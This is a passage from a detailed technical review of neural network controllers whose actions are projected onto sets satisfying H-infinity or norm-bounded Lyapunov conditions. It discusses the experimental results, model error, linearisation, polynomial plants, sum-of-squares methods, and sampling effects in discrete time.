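In adversarial episodes, an optimiser chooses the disturbance to make the policy's loss as large as possible. For the norm-bounded plants, it trains a separate disturbance network against each policy, using gradient descent every ten steps to raise the loss over the next 40 steps. The paper does not describe a separate procedure for the H-infinity case, so the adversary presumably works the same way there, within the fading limit. Gradient descent can miss the most damaging disturbance, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the losses in these episodes.

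The unprojected networks also build on the robust linear policy Kx, but their actions are applied without correction. The experiments also include robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against an adversary but has no proven guarantees for the resulting policy. The table gives the average loss over 50 episodes and the total time to run them in parallel.

| Policy | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Run time (seconds) |
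|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 181 | 219 | 0.84 |
| Robust linear policy | 165 | 206 | 0.76 |
| Projected planner | 116 | 147 | 47.8 |
| Projected PPO | 125 | 158 | 63.7 |
| Unprojected planner | 88 | 112 | 0.80 |
| Unprojected PPO | 114 | 143 | 1.03 |
| RARL | 115 | 145 | 1.00 |

The projected planner's loss was about 30 per cent lower than the robust linear policy's in both conditions, and the projected PPO's was about 24 per cent lower. Both networks did better without the projection, which raised the planner's loss by about 32 per cent and PPO's by 10 per cent. These increases were almost the same under the adversary. RARL performed about as well as the projected planner.

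None of the policies became unstable. The adversary raised every policy's loss by 21 to 27 per cent. The robust linear policy's loss rose by 25 per cent, so it was no less sensitive than the rest.

In the H-infinity row of the table, LQR was the only non-robust method with a larger loss than the projected networks. The table's caption states that the non-robust methods either became unstable or had much larger losses, but this is true only of the other row, which covers plants whose matrices A and B vary within a known range. In that row, LQR, both unprojected networks and RARL all became unstable under the adversary.

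### What the losses do not settle

The unprojected planner's loss is about half that of LQR. This is surprising because no policy has a lower loss than LQR on a linear plant without disturbances or an end to the episode. The improvement must therefore come from the disturbance or the short episodes. A fixed network generates the ordinary disturbance, so a policy may learn to anticipate it. A policy can also save control effort by ignoring what would happen after the episode ends at two seconds. The planner's loss was still lower under the adversary, at 112 against 219 for LQR, which suggests that anticipating the ordinary disturbance is not the main reason. Savings that depend on the episode ending would disappear on a plant that runs indefinitely.

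It is also unclear why the projection worsened performance so much. Donti and colleagues do not report gamma or alpha for this experiment, so readers cannot tell how tight the specification was. The solver's choice of P may also have excluded good policies, as P = 14.1 does in the scalar plant. After trying three learning rates, they also trained the projected planner with a rate ten times smaller than the unprojected planner's, but gave both 1,000 updates.

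The paper gives neither error ranges nor the number of random plants used for the averages, so the 10 per cent difference between the two PPO policies could be partly chance.

Under the adversary, the unprojected networks had lower output energy than the projected ones. They may well have met the same H-infinity limit, gamma, without projection, so the losses don't show that they violated it.

### The tests on norm-bounded models

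The results on norm-bounded models are much more favourable to the projection. Donti and colleagues used five systems: two random plants, a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and the small power grid. Each cell below gives the ordinary loss followed by the adversarial loss. "Unstable" means the loss was orders of magnitude larger than for other methods.

| Plant | Robust linear | Projected planner | Projected PPO | Unprojected planner | Unprojected PPO |
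|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unknown term depends on state only | 253 / 1009 | 69 / 1111 | 33 / 2321 | 16 / unstable | 21 / unstable |
| Random, unknown term depends on state and action | 199 / 1900 | 69 / 1855 | 80 / 1669 | 15 / unstable | 82 / unstable |
| Cart and pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 3.6 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 2.5 / 545.7 | 7.7 / 137.6 |
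| Power grid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.60 / unstable | 0.61 / unstable |

Seven of the ten unprojected networks became unstable under the adversary, and the other three had losses 5 to 21 times those of their projected counterparts. All ten projected networks stayed stable during and after training. The unprojected ones became unstable very early in training, but their ordinary losses quickly settled at good values and so did not reveal the instability. RARL became unstable on both random plants, even though it trains against an adversary.

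In ordinary episodes, the projected networks outperformed the robust linear policy on every plant, by 5 to 87 per cent. Under the adversary, they outperformed it in only five of the ten cases, which is possible because a stable policy can still have a high loss.

The difference was clearest on the power grid. Both projected networks reduced the ordinary loss from 0.73 to 0.61, but their adversarial losses were about eight and nine times that of the robust linear policy. For the projected planner, the extra loss in one adversarial episode equals the reduction in loss over about 56 ordinary ones. RARL had an adversarial loss of 2.17, well below those of both projected networks, but it has no guarantee.

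A likely reason is that the norm-bounded condition requires V to decay but does not limit control effort. In the grid's model, the unknown term does not depend on the action, so the allowed set is a half-space, which contains arbitrarily strong actions. The H-infinity condition includes the loss itself, so gamma and P cap the loss for a given disturbance energy and starting state, although the cap may be loose.

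### Why nothing diverged in the H-infinity test

Short episodes are part of the explanation. The squared size of an unstable plant's state can grow 100-fold within two seconds only if the state grows at a rate of at least 1.15 per second, so a policy that lets it grow more slowly could pass as stable. But the unprojected networks diverged on the random norm-bounded plants, which also ran for two seconds and had the same numbers of states, actions and disturbances.

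The disturbance matters more. In a norm-bounded model, a larger state permits a larger disturbance, which can push the state further still. Under the LQR policy, the scalar plant becomes approximately

dx/dt = -1.41x + w

If w may be as large as 1.5|x|, an adversary can choose w = 1.5x and make the state grow without limit. This cannot happen in the H-infinity experiment, where the bound on w depends on time instead of the state. A disturbance that never exceeds 8 cannot push the state beyond about 5.7 when the plant starts from rest, and the state shrinks as the disturbance fades.

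The limit on the adversary's disturbances shrank over time. Under such a limit, disturbances cannot make a linear plant diverge if a linear policy stabilises it, so the adversary could not make LQR diverge, however long the episode. A neural policy could still fail if a disturbance pushed the state into a region where the network chose bad actions. The shrinking limit makes this less likely, because the strongest disturbances come early and leave time to recover.

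The random plants may also have been easy to control. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021) shows how much this matters. It compares recurrent networks trained with a projection that ensures stability to ordinary ones trained without it, on six simulated tasks. On every task except steering a vehicle, the ordinary networks failed to bring the plant to rest from some starting states. The vehicle was the only plant that was stable without control, so a stability guarantee could make little difference there.

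### A test that could show the guarantee's value

An H-infinity guarantee limits the gain, so a test should measure it. That means starting the plant from rest, searching for the disturbance that produces the most output energy per unit of disturbance energy, and comparing the square root of that ratio with gamma. The losses in the H-infinity experiment cannot replace this measurement, because part of the loss comes from bringing the plant back from its random starting state.

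A stability check can miss a policy that clearly violates the specification. In the scalar plant, the policy u = -2x is stable under every disturbance of finite energy, but its gain of 2.24 exceeds the limit gamma = 2. A short test would also miss this violation, because over two units of time, starting from rest, even the worst disturbance produces a gain of only 1.47. No disturbance can push the measured gain above 2 until about 5.4 units have passed, and a constant disturbance takes 7.5 units.

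A more informative test would therefore need longer episodes and disturbances that do not fade on a fixed schedule, including slow ones and ones near the plant's resonant frequencies, where the gain is often highest. The plants should be unstable without control, and gamma should be strict enough that some unprojected networks exceed it. If none do, the test can measure only the projection's penalty and not its benefit. Repeating the test with several values of gamma, and with P chosen for a wide allowed set, would show how much of the 32 per cent penalty is avoidable.

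Testing the networks on disturbances unlike those in training would also help. If unprojected networks stayed within gamma there too, an engineer might reasonably prefer them for their lower loss, unless the application requires a proof.

Other work on neural controllers does examine the gain directly. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* certifies an L2 gain for a pendulum with limited torque, under a disturbance of at most a tenth of the torque limit. The proof covers one small plant, but it bounds the quantity that an H-infinity specification limits.

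### Run times

The projection made the H-infinity policies about 60 times slower to run. For 50 episodes run in parallel, it added 47 seconds to the planner's time and 63 seconds to PPO's, an average of 4.7 and 6.3 milliseconds for each of the 10,000 actions. The simulated controller acts every 10 milliseconds, but a controller for one plant would not benefit from processing 50 episodes together, so these averages do not show whether it could run fast enough on the laptop that Donti and colleagues used.

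The iterative solver probably accounts for most of the added run time. When the allowed set is a half-space, a short formula gives the projection, and the planner's run time on one random norm-bounded plant rose only from 0.61 to 0.73 seconds. On the other, which needs the iterative solver, it rose from 0.62 to 15.1 seconds. Projecting onto the H-infinity ellipsoid requires searching for only one number, so a dedicated routine should be far faster.

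The projection also slows training. Donti and colleagues give no training times for the H-infinity case, but on the random norm-bounded plant that needs the iterative solver, the projection increased training time from 26 to 221 minutes for the planner and from 1.7 to more than 19 hours for PPO.

The projection was still much faster than robust model predictive control, which solves new matrix inequalities while the plant runs. On the norm-bounded plants, the predictive controller took between 602 and 3,349 seconds for the 50 episodes, while no projected network took more than 26 seconds. The predictive controller's ordinary losses were the same as those of the robust linear policy.

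### Later tests

There seems to be no later published test of the H-infinity version. Donti and colleagues released their code, which was last updated in April 2021. Other users had made nine copies of the repository by April 2024, but that count doesn't show how they used the code.

Work extending the method to nonlinear plants has not filled the gap. Urieli described experimental validation as ongoing in 2024. The patent application *Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness* reports no experiments, but it outlines a useful one in which an engineer would train a separate network for each of several values of gamma, measure how robust each network is, and choose between them. Its example values range from 0.1 to 1. None of these would work for the scalar plant, where no P is valid when gamma is 1 or less, so the range has to suit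 the plant and the weights.

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) projects a network's output onto the solutions of a linear matrix inequality, so that the network can produce a controller together with its certificate. On a family of disturbed linear plants, networks with this projection layer satisfied the inequalities far more reliably than networks trained with penalties, even when the test plants differed from those in training. This could speed up the search for P, but the experiments didn't measure the benefits or drawbacks of projecting each action.

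## Errors in the plant model and nonlinear plants

The H-infinity guarantee assumes that A, B and G are known and constant. Actuators wear, loads change and most plants are nonlinear, so the matrices are approximations. The guarantee still holds despite some of these errors because the dissipation condition holds for every disturbance w, whether w comes from outside the plant or from model error.

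### Model error as a disturbance

Let the true plant be

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + G(w + e)

where e is the model error, which may depend on the state, the action and time. An allowed action satisfies the dissipation condition for any value of w + e. When no outside disturbance acts, the condition becomes

dV/dt + alpha V + sigma (|z|² - gamma² |e|²) ≤ 0

where z is the performance output. If |e| never exceeds |z|/gamma, the bracket is never negative, and V decays at the rate alpha just as it would with an exact model. A specification with gamma = 2 therefore tolerates model errors up to half the size of the performance output.

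Suppose the actuator in the scalar plant loses half its strength, so that dx/dt = x + 0.5u + w. The model error, -0.5u, is at most half the size of the output, √(x² + u²), so every policy in the wedge stays stable. The disturbance gain still rises, by amounts that vary widely across the wedge.

| Actuator strength lost | Gain under u = -2.39x | Gain under u = -4x | Gain under u = -5.61x |
|---|---|---|---|
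| None | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| 25 per cent | 3.27 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| 50 per cent | 13.4 | 4.12 | 3.16 |
| 60 per cent | diverges | 6.87 | 4.58 |

At a 60 per cent actuator loss, the weakest allowed policy no longer counteracts the plant's growth. The central policy stays stable until the loss reaches 75 per cent. A network that saves control effort by moving to the weak edge of the wedge therefore tolerates less model error than the central policy, although the same certificate covers both.

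A limit on the gain survives if the error is somewhat smaller than the tolerance. Suppose that |e| is at most delta |z|, with delta below 1/gamma. Starting from rest, the size of z is then at most gamma times the size of w plus gamma delta times the size of z itself, which gives

gain ≤ gamma/(1 - gamma delta)

For a 25 per cent loss this limit is 4, and the highest gain in the table is 3.27. For a 50 per cent loss the denominator is zero, so there is no finite limit on the gain and only stability is guaranteed.

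The same reasoning covers errors in A. Every allowed action in the scalar plant has size at least 2.39|x|, so the output is at least 2.59|x|. The tolerated error is then at least 1.29|x|, so the plant's growth rate could be 2.29 instead of 1 without making any allowed policy unstable. Errors in G matter less. If the true G is 20 per cent larger than the modelled one, the limit on the gain also rises by 20 per cent, from 2 to 2.4.

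Tolerance to actuator loss also explains why no P works for gamma at or below 1 in this plant. Such a P would certify that the state still decays after the actuator fails completely, which is impossible when the plant is unstable.

Some errors depend on past as well as current values of z, such as those caused by a vibration that the model leaves out. They may exceed |z|/gamma at times even when their total energy is small. The same calculation, with energies in place of instantaneous sizes, shows that the plant still returns to rest if the L2 gain from z to e is below 1/gamma.

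All of this requires the error to enter the plant equation through G. In the power grid, G has one column, which describes how an imbalance between demand and solar power moves the three states. A mistake about how quickly the diesel generator responds would usually push the state in another direction, which the H-infinity condition does not cover. Adding columns to G fixes this but narrows the allowed set. In the scalar plant, a second disturbance half as strong as the first reduces the slack from 2.6 to 1.6. A second disturbance of equal strength makes the slack negative, and P then has to be at least 4.63.

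### Writing the error into the specification

An engineer who knows roughly how wrong the model may be can put that knowledge into the specification. The norm-bounded model does this:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|

The known matrices C and D describe how the error may grow with the state and the action. Donti and colleagues then require only that V decay, dV/dt ≤ -alpha V, for every w within the bound. The worst w has length |Cx + Du| and points along G'Px, so an action is allowed if

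2x'P(Ax + Bu) + 2|G'Px| |Cx + Du| + alpha x'Px ≤ 0

Here the error may grow with the size of the action, so the controller cannot compute the worst disturbance before it knows the action. The set of allowed actions is still convex because it is a slice through a second-order cone. When the action has two components, the set's boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or one branch of a hyperbola. Donti and colleagues divide the inequality by |G'Px| to put it into standard cone form. This fails at states where G'Px = 0, but the undivided inequality can still be used there.

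For a scalar plant that may lose up to half its actuator strength, the bound is |w| ≤ 0.5|u|. The condition then allows the policy u = -kx for every k ≥ 2.1. If the loss may reach 60 per cent, the minimum k rises to 2.63. Neither case has an upper limit on k, because the condition does not include control effort.

The set is simpler when D = 0, so that the error depends only on the state. The inequality is then linear in u, and the allowed set is a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. With eta = 2B'Px and

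zeta = -x'(2PA + alpha P)x - 2|G'Px| |Cx|

an action is allowed if eta'u ≤ zeta, and the projection of a proposal a is

u = a - max(0, (eta'a - zeta)/(eta'eta)) eta

This projection takes the larger of zero and a number, as many neural networks already do between their layers, so it needs no search and is easy to differentiate. For example, in the plant dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂ + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, the condition at x = 1 is u₁ + u₂ ≤ -1.55. The proposed action (-1, 0) exceeds this limit by 0.55, so the projection subtracts 0.275 from each input, giving (-1.275, -0.275).

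Donti and colleagues also consider polytopic models, in which the pair (A, B) may vary over time but is always a mixture of several known pairs. Each known pair adds one linear inequality, so the allowed set is an intersection of half-spaces. Projecting onto it requires solving a small quadratic program.

The norm-bounded LMI is the H-infinity LMI with gamma = 1 and Cx + Du as the performance output. The linear policy obtained with P therefore has a gain of at most 1 from w to Cx + Du. Other actions in the cone-shaped set may not have this property, because the set accounts only for w within the bound.

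As a result, the norm-bounded guarantee does not limit the effect of outside disturbances on the performance output. For example, the policy u = -2.1x passes the test for a half-strength actuator, but if the actuator loses half its strength, the state decays at a rate of only 0.05 and the disturbance gain is about 47. However, the decay rate implies a loose limit on how far a bounded outside disturbance can move the state.

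The bound |Cx + Du| is also zero when the plant is at rest. This suits model error, which usually vanishes there, but not an outside disturbance. Donti and colleagues nevertheless use the norm-bounded model for the imbalance between demand and solar power in a power grid. They draw C at random and set D to zero, reasoning that the imbalance is correlated with the state and probably not with the actions. Under this model, no imbalance can arise while the grid is exactly at its target. The H-infinity model describes a real grid better in this respect, because a passing cloud can cause an imbalance at any moment.

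A plant with both problems needs both terms in one condition. If the model error p enters through a matrix H, with |p| ≤ |Cx + Du|, and outside disturbances enter through G, then the allowed actions satisfy

sigma u'Ru + 2x'PBu + x'Mx + 2|H'Px| |Cx + Du| ≤ 0

where M is the same matrix as in the H-infinity condition. The set is convex, though no longer an ellipsoid in general. In the scalar plant with an actuator that may lose half its strength, no linear policy keeps the gain within 2 after the loss, so gamma has to rise. With gamma = 4 and P = 14, the allowed gains k run from 4.48 to 9.52, and every policy in that range meets the limit of 4 however much strength the actuator has lost, up to half. Hays and Wu, in *Nonlinear Robust H∞ Control With State-Dependent Scaling*, design controllers for this combination in plants with polynomial equations, although without a neural network.

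### Linearisation and the region where it holds

Most plants are nonlinear, and A and B come from linearisation. For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u) with f(0, 0) = 0, A and B are the matrices of derivatives of f with respect to x and u at the rest point. The difference between f and the linear model is small near the rest point and grows with distance from it, so any bound on the difference holds only within some region.

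Donti and colleagues linearised the cart and the quadrotor from their experiments in this way and described the remaining error with the norm-bounded model. For the cart, they considered positions within 1.5 metres of the target, speeds up to 2 metres per second, pole angles up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), angular speeds up to 1.5 radians per second, and forces up to 10 newtons. Each component of the error depends on only three of these quantities, so a grid with 50 values per quantity has 125,000 points. They used a linear program to find the tightest quadratic functions that exceed the squared error at every grid point, and obtained C and D from those functions.

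This check could miss a larger error between the grid points, and Donti and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be slightly inexact. The error is smooth and the grid is fairly fine, so any excess is probably small, and a modest safety factor might well cover it.

The choice of region is a bigger weakness. The proof holds only if the state never leaves the region where the bound is valid. Since V decreases under the projected policy, the state stays inside if some ellipsoid x'Px ≤ c contains every starting state and fits within the region. Donti and colleagues state this requirement but say their heuristic for choosing the region ensures it only approximately. They ran the ordinary LQR policy from 50 starting states and drew a box around the states it reached. A neural policy under an adversarial disturbance may drive the state outside that box.

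The requirement would be easy to check afterwards. On the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ c, the largest value of the ith state component is √(c (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), which has to lie within the box. A box of starting states fits inside the ellipsoid if its corners do. The cart also needs a check on the force, because its error bound assumes at most 10 newtons. The ellipsoid restricts only the state, and the cone-shaped set may contain stronger actions. The quadrotor doesn't need this check because its thrust enters the equations linearly.

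The guarantee for these two plants therefore holds only if the bounds are correct. Every projected policy remained stable in the tests, which supports the bounds but does not prove them.

Donti and colleagues describe a way to obtain a proof. By the mean value theorem, f(x, u) equals a matrix of derivatives, evaluated at points between rest and (x, u), times the vector (x, u). Bounding each derivative over the region turns the nonlinear plant into a polytopic model whose corners combine the derivatives' extreme values. The number of corners doubles with every derivative that varies, and they warn that it could reach 2 to the power of (s + a)², where s and a are the numbers of states and actions. That is about 34 million for the cart.

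But only six of the cart's derivatives vary, which gives 64 corners, and a solver can easily handle 64 small matrix inequalities. The quadrotor has 12 varying derivatives and 4,096 corners, which is harder but may still be feasible. A polytopic model treats the derivatives as varying independently, so it may be too pessimistic for any P to satisfy all the inequalities. Donti and colleagues chose the norm-bounded model because it gives a much smaller problem. A semidefinite program can rigorously convert the polytope into a norm-bounded model, but they warn that the resulting bounds may be loose.

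Tighter proven bounds have since become practical. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that solvers often ignore linearisation error or estimate it by sampling, which can understate it. The error equals half the second derivatives at some intermediate point, times products of the displacements. They use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to bound this error at every point of a box.

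Fang and colleagues move from the centre to the target one coordinate at a time, so that most second derivatives need checking only over a part of the box where some coordinates are still fixed. This can give tighter error limits than checking every derivative over the whole box. For example, take x₁²x₂ with both coordinates between -1 and 1. Its linearisation at zero is zero, so the true error lies between -1 and 1. Using the whole box for every derivative gives limits of -3 and 3. Moving x₁ first gives -2 and 2, and moving x₂ first gives the exact limits of -1 and 1.

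They compute such bounds while the controller runs, for plants with up to 168 states. Their controller plans a trajectory in discrete time rather than using projection, but an engineer could compute the same bounds offline and use them in place of the grid. A norm-bounded model requires an error limit proportional to the distance from rest. The limits on the second derivatives provide one, because an error of at most h|x|²/2 is also at most (hr/2)|x| inside a region of radius r.

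### A cubic term that destabilises the plant

With H-infinity specifications, outside disturbances make it harder to stay inside the region. Add a cubic term to the scalar plant:

dx/dt = x + x³ + u + w

If the controller still uses the linear model, the x³ term is a model error. For every policy in the wedge, this error stays within the tolerance of half the size of the output as long as |x| is below 1.14. Without outside disturbances, the system returns to rest from any state in this region. The weakest policy, u = -2.39x, fails when |x| is 1.18 or more, so the certified bound of 1.14 is close to the true limit.

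An outside disturbance can push the state out of this region. Under the weakest policy, a constant disturbance just above 0.63 makes the state grow without limit, even from rest. Under the central policy, the threshold is 2. On the exact linear plant, no bounded disturbance can make the state grow without limit.

Giving the controller the true equation helps only partly. With V = 4x² and the same specification as before, the condition for an allowed action becomes

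u² + 8xu + 13.4x² + 8x⁴ ≤ 0

The slack is now 2.6x² - 8x⁴, which is negative when |x| exceeds 0.57, so no action satisfies the full condition there. At x = 0.5 the allowed interval runs from -2.39 to -1.61, about half as wide as the interval computed from the linear model.

The gain limit of 2 holds as long as the state stays within |x| ≤ 0.57. By the peak bound on V, a plant that starts from rest stays within this range if the total disturbance energy is at most 0.325. A finite-energy specification sets no upper limit on that energy, so an engineer who relies on a local model has to add one.

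A larger P extends the region, to |x| ≤ 1.63 for P = 10 and |x| ≤ 3.73 for P = 40, but no finite P removes the limit. Cancelling the cubic term requires an action that grows like x³, and the control effort then grows like x⁶. A quadratic storage function cannot offset this effort at large states, because the fastest rate at which it can decrease under such an action grows only like x⁴.

### Polynomial models

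Urieli proposed the polynomial extension in a workshop abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML, partly because a method that assumes a linear model may fail to stabilise a nonlinear plant. No full paper or experimental results seem to have followed. The patent application *Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness*, published as US 2026/0029756 on 29 January 2026, closely follows the abstract's wording and adds the matrices.

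The model is

dx/dt = Am(x) + Bu + Gw

where m(x) is a vector of monomials, the products of powers of the state components. For two states and degree two, they are x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The storage function is V = m'Pm, a quadratic function of the monomials and so a polynomial of higher degree in the state. Let M(x) be the matrix of derivatives of m with respect to x, so that dm/dt = M dx/dt. Removing the worst disturbance as before gives

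sigma u'Ru + 2m'PMBu + m'(PMA + A'M'P + alpha P + sigma Q + PMGG'M'P/(sigma gamma²))m ≤ 0

The patent application gives this inequality with sigma = 1/2 and without the decay term alpha P. Once the controller has measured the state, m and M contain only known numbers, so the allowed set is again an ellipsoid with axes set by R. The matrices B, G and R may also depend on the state.

Replacing the added x³ with -x³ shows what the extension can gain. The plant is now dx/dt = x - x³ + u + w, and the cubic term pulls the state back towards zero. With V = 4x², the condition is

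u² + 8xu + 13.4x² - 8x⁴ ≤ 0

At x = 1 the allowed actions run from -7.26 to -0.74, compared with -5.61 to -2.39 under the linear model. When |x| is above 1.29, the controller may do nothing, because the plant's own dynamics meet the condition. A network could use much less control effort there than the linear model would require.

According to the patent application, the nonlinear version allows a larger set of actions without compromising robustness. This is true for -x³. For +x³, the nonlinear set is smaller than the linear one, and it has to be, because the linear model allows actions that fail the condition on the true plant.

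A polynomial model is often still an approximation, because the equations for a pendulum or a tilting drone contain sines and cosines. At an angle of 0.2 radians, the linear approximation to the sine is off by 0.0013, and the cubic one by about 0.000003. At 1 radian, the errors are 0.16 and 0.008. The remaining error may be small enough for the H-infinity tolerance to cover, but a proof for the real plant still needs a bound on that error and a region where the bound holds.

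### Finding P for a polynomial plant

For a polynomial plant, the matrix entries depend on the state x, so a single LMI is no longer enough and the inequality must hold at each x. Lu and Doyle (1995) recognised that conditions for nonlinear H-infinity control take this form, called a state-dependent LMI. It is convex but amounts to infinitely many constraints.

Sum-of-squares programming replaces conditions that must hold for every x with a finite test. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative. Prajna, Papachristodoulou and colleagues explain in *SOSTOOLS and its Control Applications* that such a sum exists exactly when the polynomial equals Z'EZ, where Z is a vector of monomials up to half its degree and E is a constant positive semidefinite matrix. Finding E is an ordinary semidefinite program. To show that a matrix F(x) is positive semidefinite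 for every x, the engineer introduces a new vector y and requires y'F(x)y to be a sum of squares.

With the -x³ term, the slack in the scalar plant is 2.6x² + 8x⁴. This is a sum of squares, so P = 4 works at every state. *Nonlinear Control Synthesis by Sum of Squares Optimization* (2004) used sums of squares to design nonlinear controllers with H-infinity objectives, long before anyone combined the approach with neural networks.

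The test can reject a valid P because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ - 3x²y² + 1, is the standard example. The size of the program is a more practical concern. Prajna and colleagues report that, for a 4 × 4 matrix of degree 4 in three variables, the unknown matrix E is 84 × 84, or 40 × 40 if the software exploits the problem's structure. E grows quickly with both the number of states and the degree. They also warn that rounding errors can make a numerical solution unreliable, and describe an experimental option that converts it into an exact rational one.

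Higher monomials also cause a problem because the state-dependent LMI treats the entries of m as independent, although x² is determined by x. The rate of change of x² is 2x dx/dt, which is zero at x = 0, so no action can make that entry fall there. If the condition demands decay through alpha V, or if Q weights every monomial, then no P satisfies the LMI at x = 0. A designer who uses the LMI in the patent application would have to leave the higher monomials unweighted and do without a specified decay rate.

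Using only the state itself, m(x) = x, avoids this problem. A(x) is then a matrix of polynomials, and V is quadratic. This is enough for -x³ but not for +x³, where no quadratic V works at every state. A quartic one does. With V = 4x² + 2x⁴, the central action is -4(x + x³) and the slack is

2.6x² + 7.8x⁴ + 4x⁶

which is positive at every nonzero state. At x = 1 the allowed actions run from -11.79 to -4.21. The gain limit of 2 and the decay rate now hold everywhere.

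Finding such a V by computer is harder than finding a quadratic one. Zheng and Wu, in *Nonlinear Output Feedback H∞ Control for Polynomial Nonlinear Systems*, explain that a general polynomial V makes the problem non-convex because the condition contains products of V's derivatives. They first fix the controller, which makes the condition linear in V, and use a sum-of-squares program to find the V with the lowest gamma. They then fix that V, compute a new controller from a formula, and repeat. The previous V remains a valid choice, so gamma never rises between rounds.

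Zheng and Wu tested this on a simulated mass with a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They started from a quadratic V with gamma = 1.55, and three rounds with quartic functions lowered gamma to 1.36, 1.11 and 1.02. These values hold only while the speed is below √3, because they restricted the search to that region. They note that requiring a controller to be valid everywhere is often too demanding, and that local controllers often perform better.

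Their controller is the central action for the V they find, so the projection method could use that V directly. But minimising gamma lets the network deviate only slightly from the central action, as it does for linear plants. When the mass is at rest 0.1 units from its target, the central action is about -0.097. With gamma = 1.02, the network could deviate from this by only about 15 per cent in either direction. Keeping the final V and relaxing gamma to 1.55 would increase the allowed deviation to about 60 per cent.

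The patent application also allows for plants with unknown equations. A controller runs the plant or a simulation, and software fits the polynomial's coefficients to the data. Any error in the fit carries over to the allowed set. Suppose the true cubic term in the scalar plant is -0.8x³ and the fitted one is -x³. With V = 4x², the correct interval at x = 1 runs from -7 to -1, but the controller would accept actions up to -0.74, including an action of -0.8, which violates the condition on the real plant.

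The application gives no bound on such errors. *Sum-of-Squares Data-driven Robustly Stabilizing and Contracting Controller Synthesis for Polynomial Nonlinear Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for stability, with controllers that allow for uncertainty in a polynomial model learned from data. For the projection method, the simplest approach is to treat a range of coefficients as a polytopic model and require the H-infinity inequality to hold at each extreme value. Each extreme contributes one ellipsoid, and the allowed set is their intersection. In the example, a cubic coefficient known only to lie between -1.2 and -0.8 gives an allowed interval from -7 to -1 at x = 1, so the network can still use most of the additional actions that the nonlinear model allows.

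## Sampling, actuator limits and measurement error

Even with an exact plant model, the proof assumes that the controller corrects its action continuously, can apply actions of any size and knows the exact state. Real hardware meets none of these assumptions.

### Holding the action between samples

A digital controller reads the state every h seconds and keeps the action constant in between, an arrangement called a zero-order hold. If the scalar plant starts a hold at state x with the action -kx and no disturbance acts, its state at the end of the hold is

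(e^h - k(e^h - 1)) x

The state shrinks from sample to sample only if the factor in front of x lies between -1 and 1. For k above 1, h must therefore be less than ln((k + 1)/(k - 1)). If the hold is longer, the action overshoots. With k = 5.61 and h = 0.5, the state changes sign and roughly doubles at every sample.

| Gain k | Where it appears | Stable for h below | Gain limit of 2 met for h below |
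|---|---|---|---|
| 2.39 | weak edge, P = 4 | 0.89 s | 0.56 s |
| 4 | central action, P = 4 | 0.51 s | 0.33 s |
| 5.61 | strong edge, P = 4 | 0.36 s | 0.24 s |
| 17.28 | strong edge, P = 10 | 0.116 s | 0.077 s |
| 24.99 | strong edge, P = 14.1 | 0.080 s | 0.053 s |

The last column assumes that the disturbance is also constant during each hold, and it counts output energy only at the samples. A larger P allows stronger actions and so needs faster sampling. P = 14.1, which minimises the usual LMI objective, needs sampling about 4.5 times as fast as P = 4.

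The original proof fails well before the plant becomes unstable. If the controller applies the central action u = -4 at x = 1 and holds it, the undisturbed state falls to 0.71 within 0.09 seconds, where -4 is too strong to be in the allowed set. If the held action starts on the strong edge of the set, it leaves the set immediately.

Donti and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes continuous actions. For each task, they chose one of four time steps between 0.005 and 0.05 seconds, long enough for unprojected policies to fail within an episode but short enough to approximate continuous time. The cart had the longest step, 0.05 seconds. The steps were probably short enough, since every projected policy stayed stable, but they were chosen by tuning and have no proof behind them. In the scalar plant, P = 40 allows a gain of 73.39, which is unstable for any hold longer than 0.027 seconds.

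Slower sampling can make a continuous-time design fail. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2021), in *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, simulated a pendulum-like plant whose controller acts every 0.2 seconds. A controller that chose the smallest action satisfying a continuous-time Lyapunov condition did not stabilise the plant. A second controller, which required the Lyapunov function V to fall over the whole sampling period, did. This second condition is quadratic in the action, whereas the continuous-time condition is linear and allows arbitrarily strong actions.

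### The allowed set in discrete time

The same change works for the H-infinity condition. Let the next state be Ax + Bu + Gw, where A, B and G now describe one full step, and let y = Ax + Bu be the next state without a disturbance. With sigma = 1, the dissipation condition becomes

(y + Gw)'P(y + Gw) - (1 - a)x'Px + x'Qx + u'Ru - gamma² |w|² ≤ 0

where a is the fraction of V that must disappear at each step when no disturbance acts. The terms that contain w are

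2y'PGw - w'(gamma² I - G'PG)w

If gamma² I - G'PG is positive definite, their sum is largest at w* = (gamma² I - G'PG)⁻¹G'Py. Substituting this value gives the discrete-time allowed set:

y'(P + PG(gamma² I - G'PG)⁻¹G'P)y + x'Qx + u'Ru ≤ (1 - a)x'Px

The worst disturbance now depends on the action through y. The controller can no longer compute it in advance but doesn't need to, because the formula already accounts for it. The matrix in the first bracket also appears in the discrete-time bounded real lemma, a standard test of the H-infinity norm. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) applies this lemma to linear policies.

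Calling that matrix T and expanding y gives

u'(R + B'TB)u + 2x'A'TBu + x'(A'TA + Q - (1 - a)P)x ≤ 0

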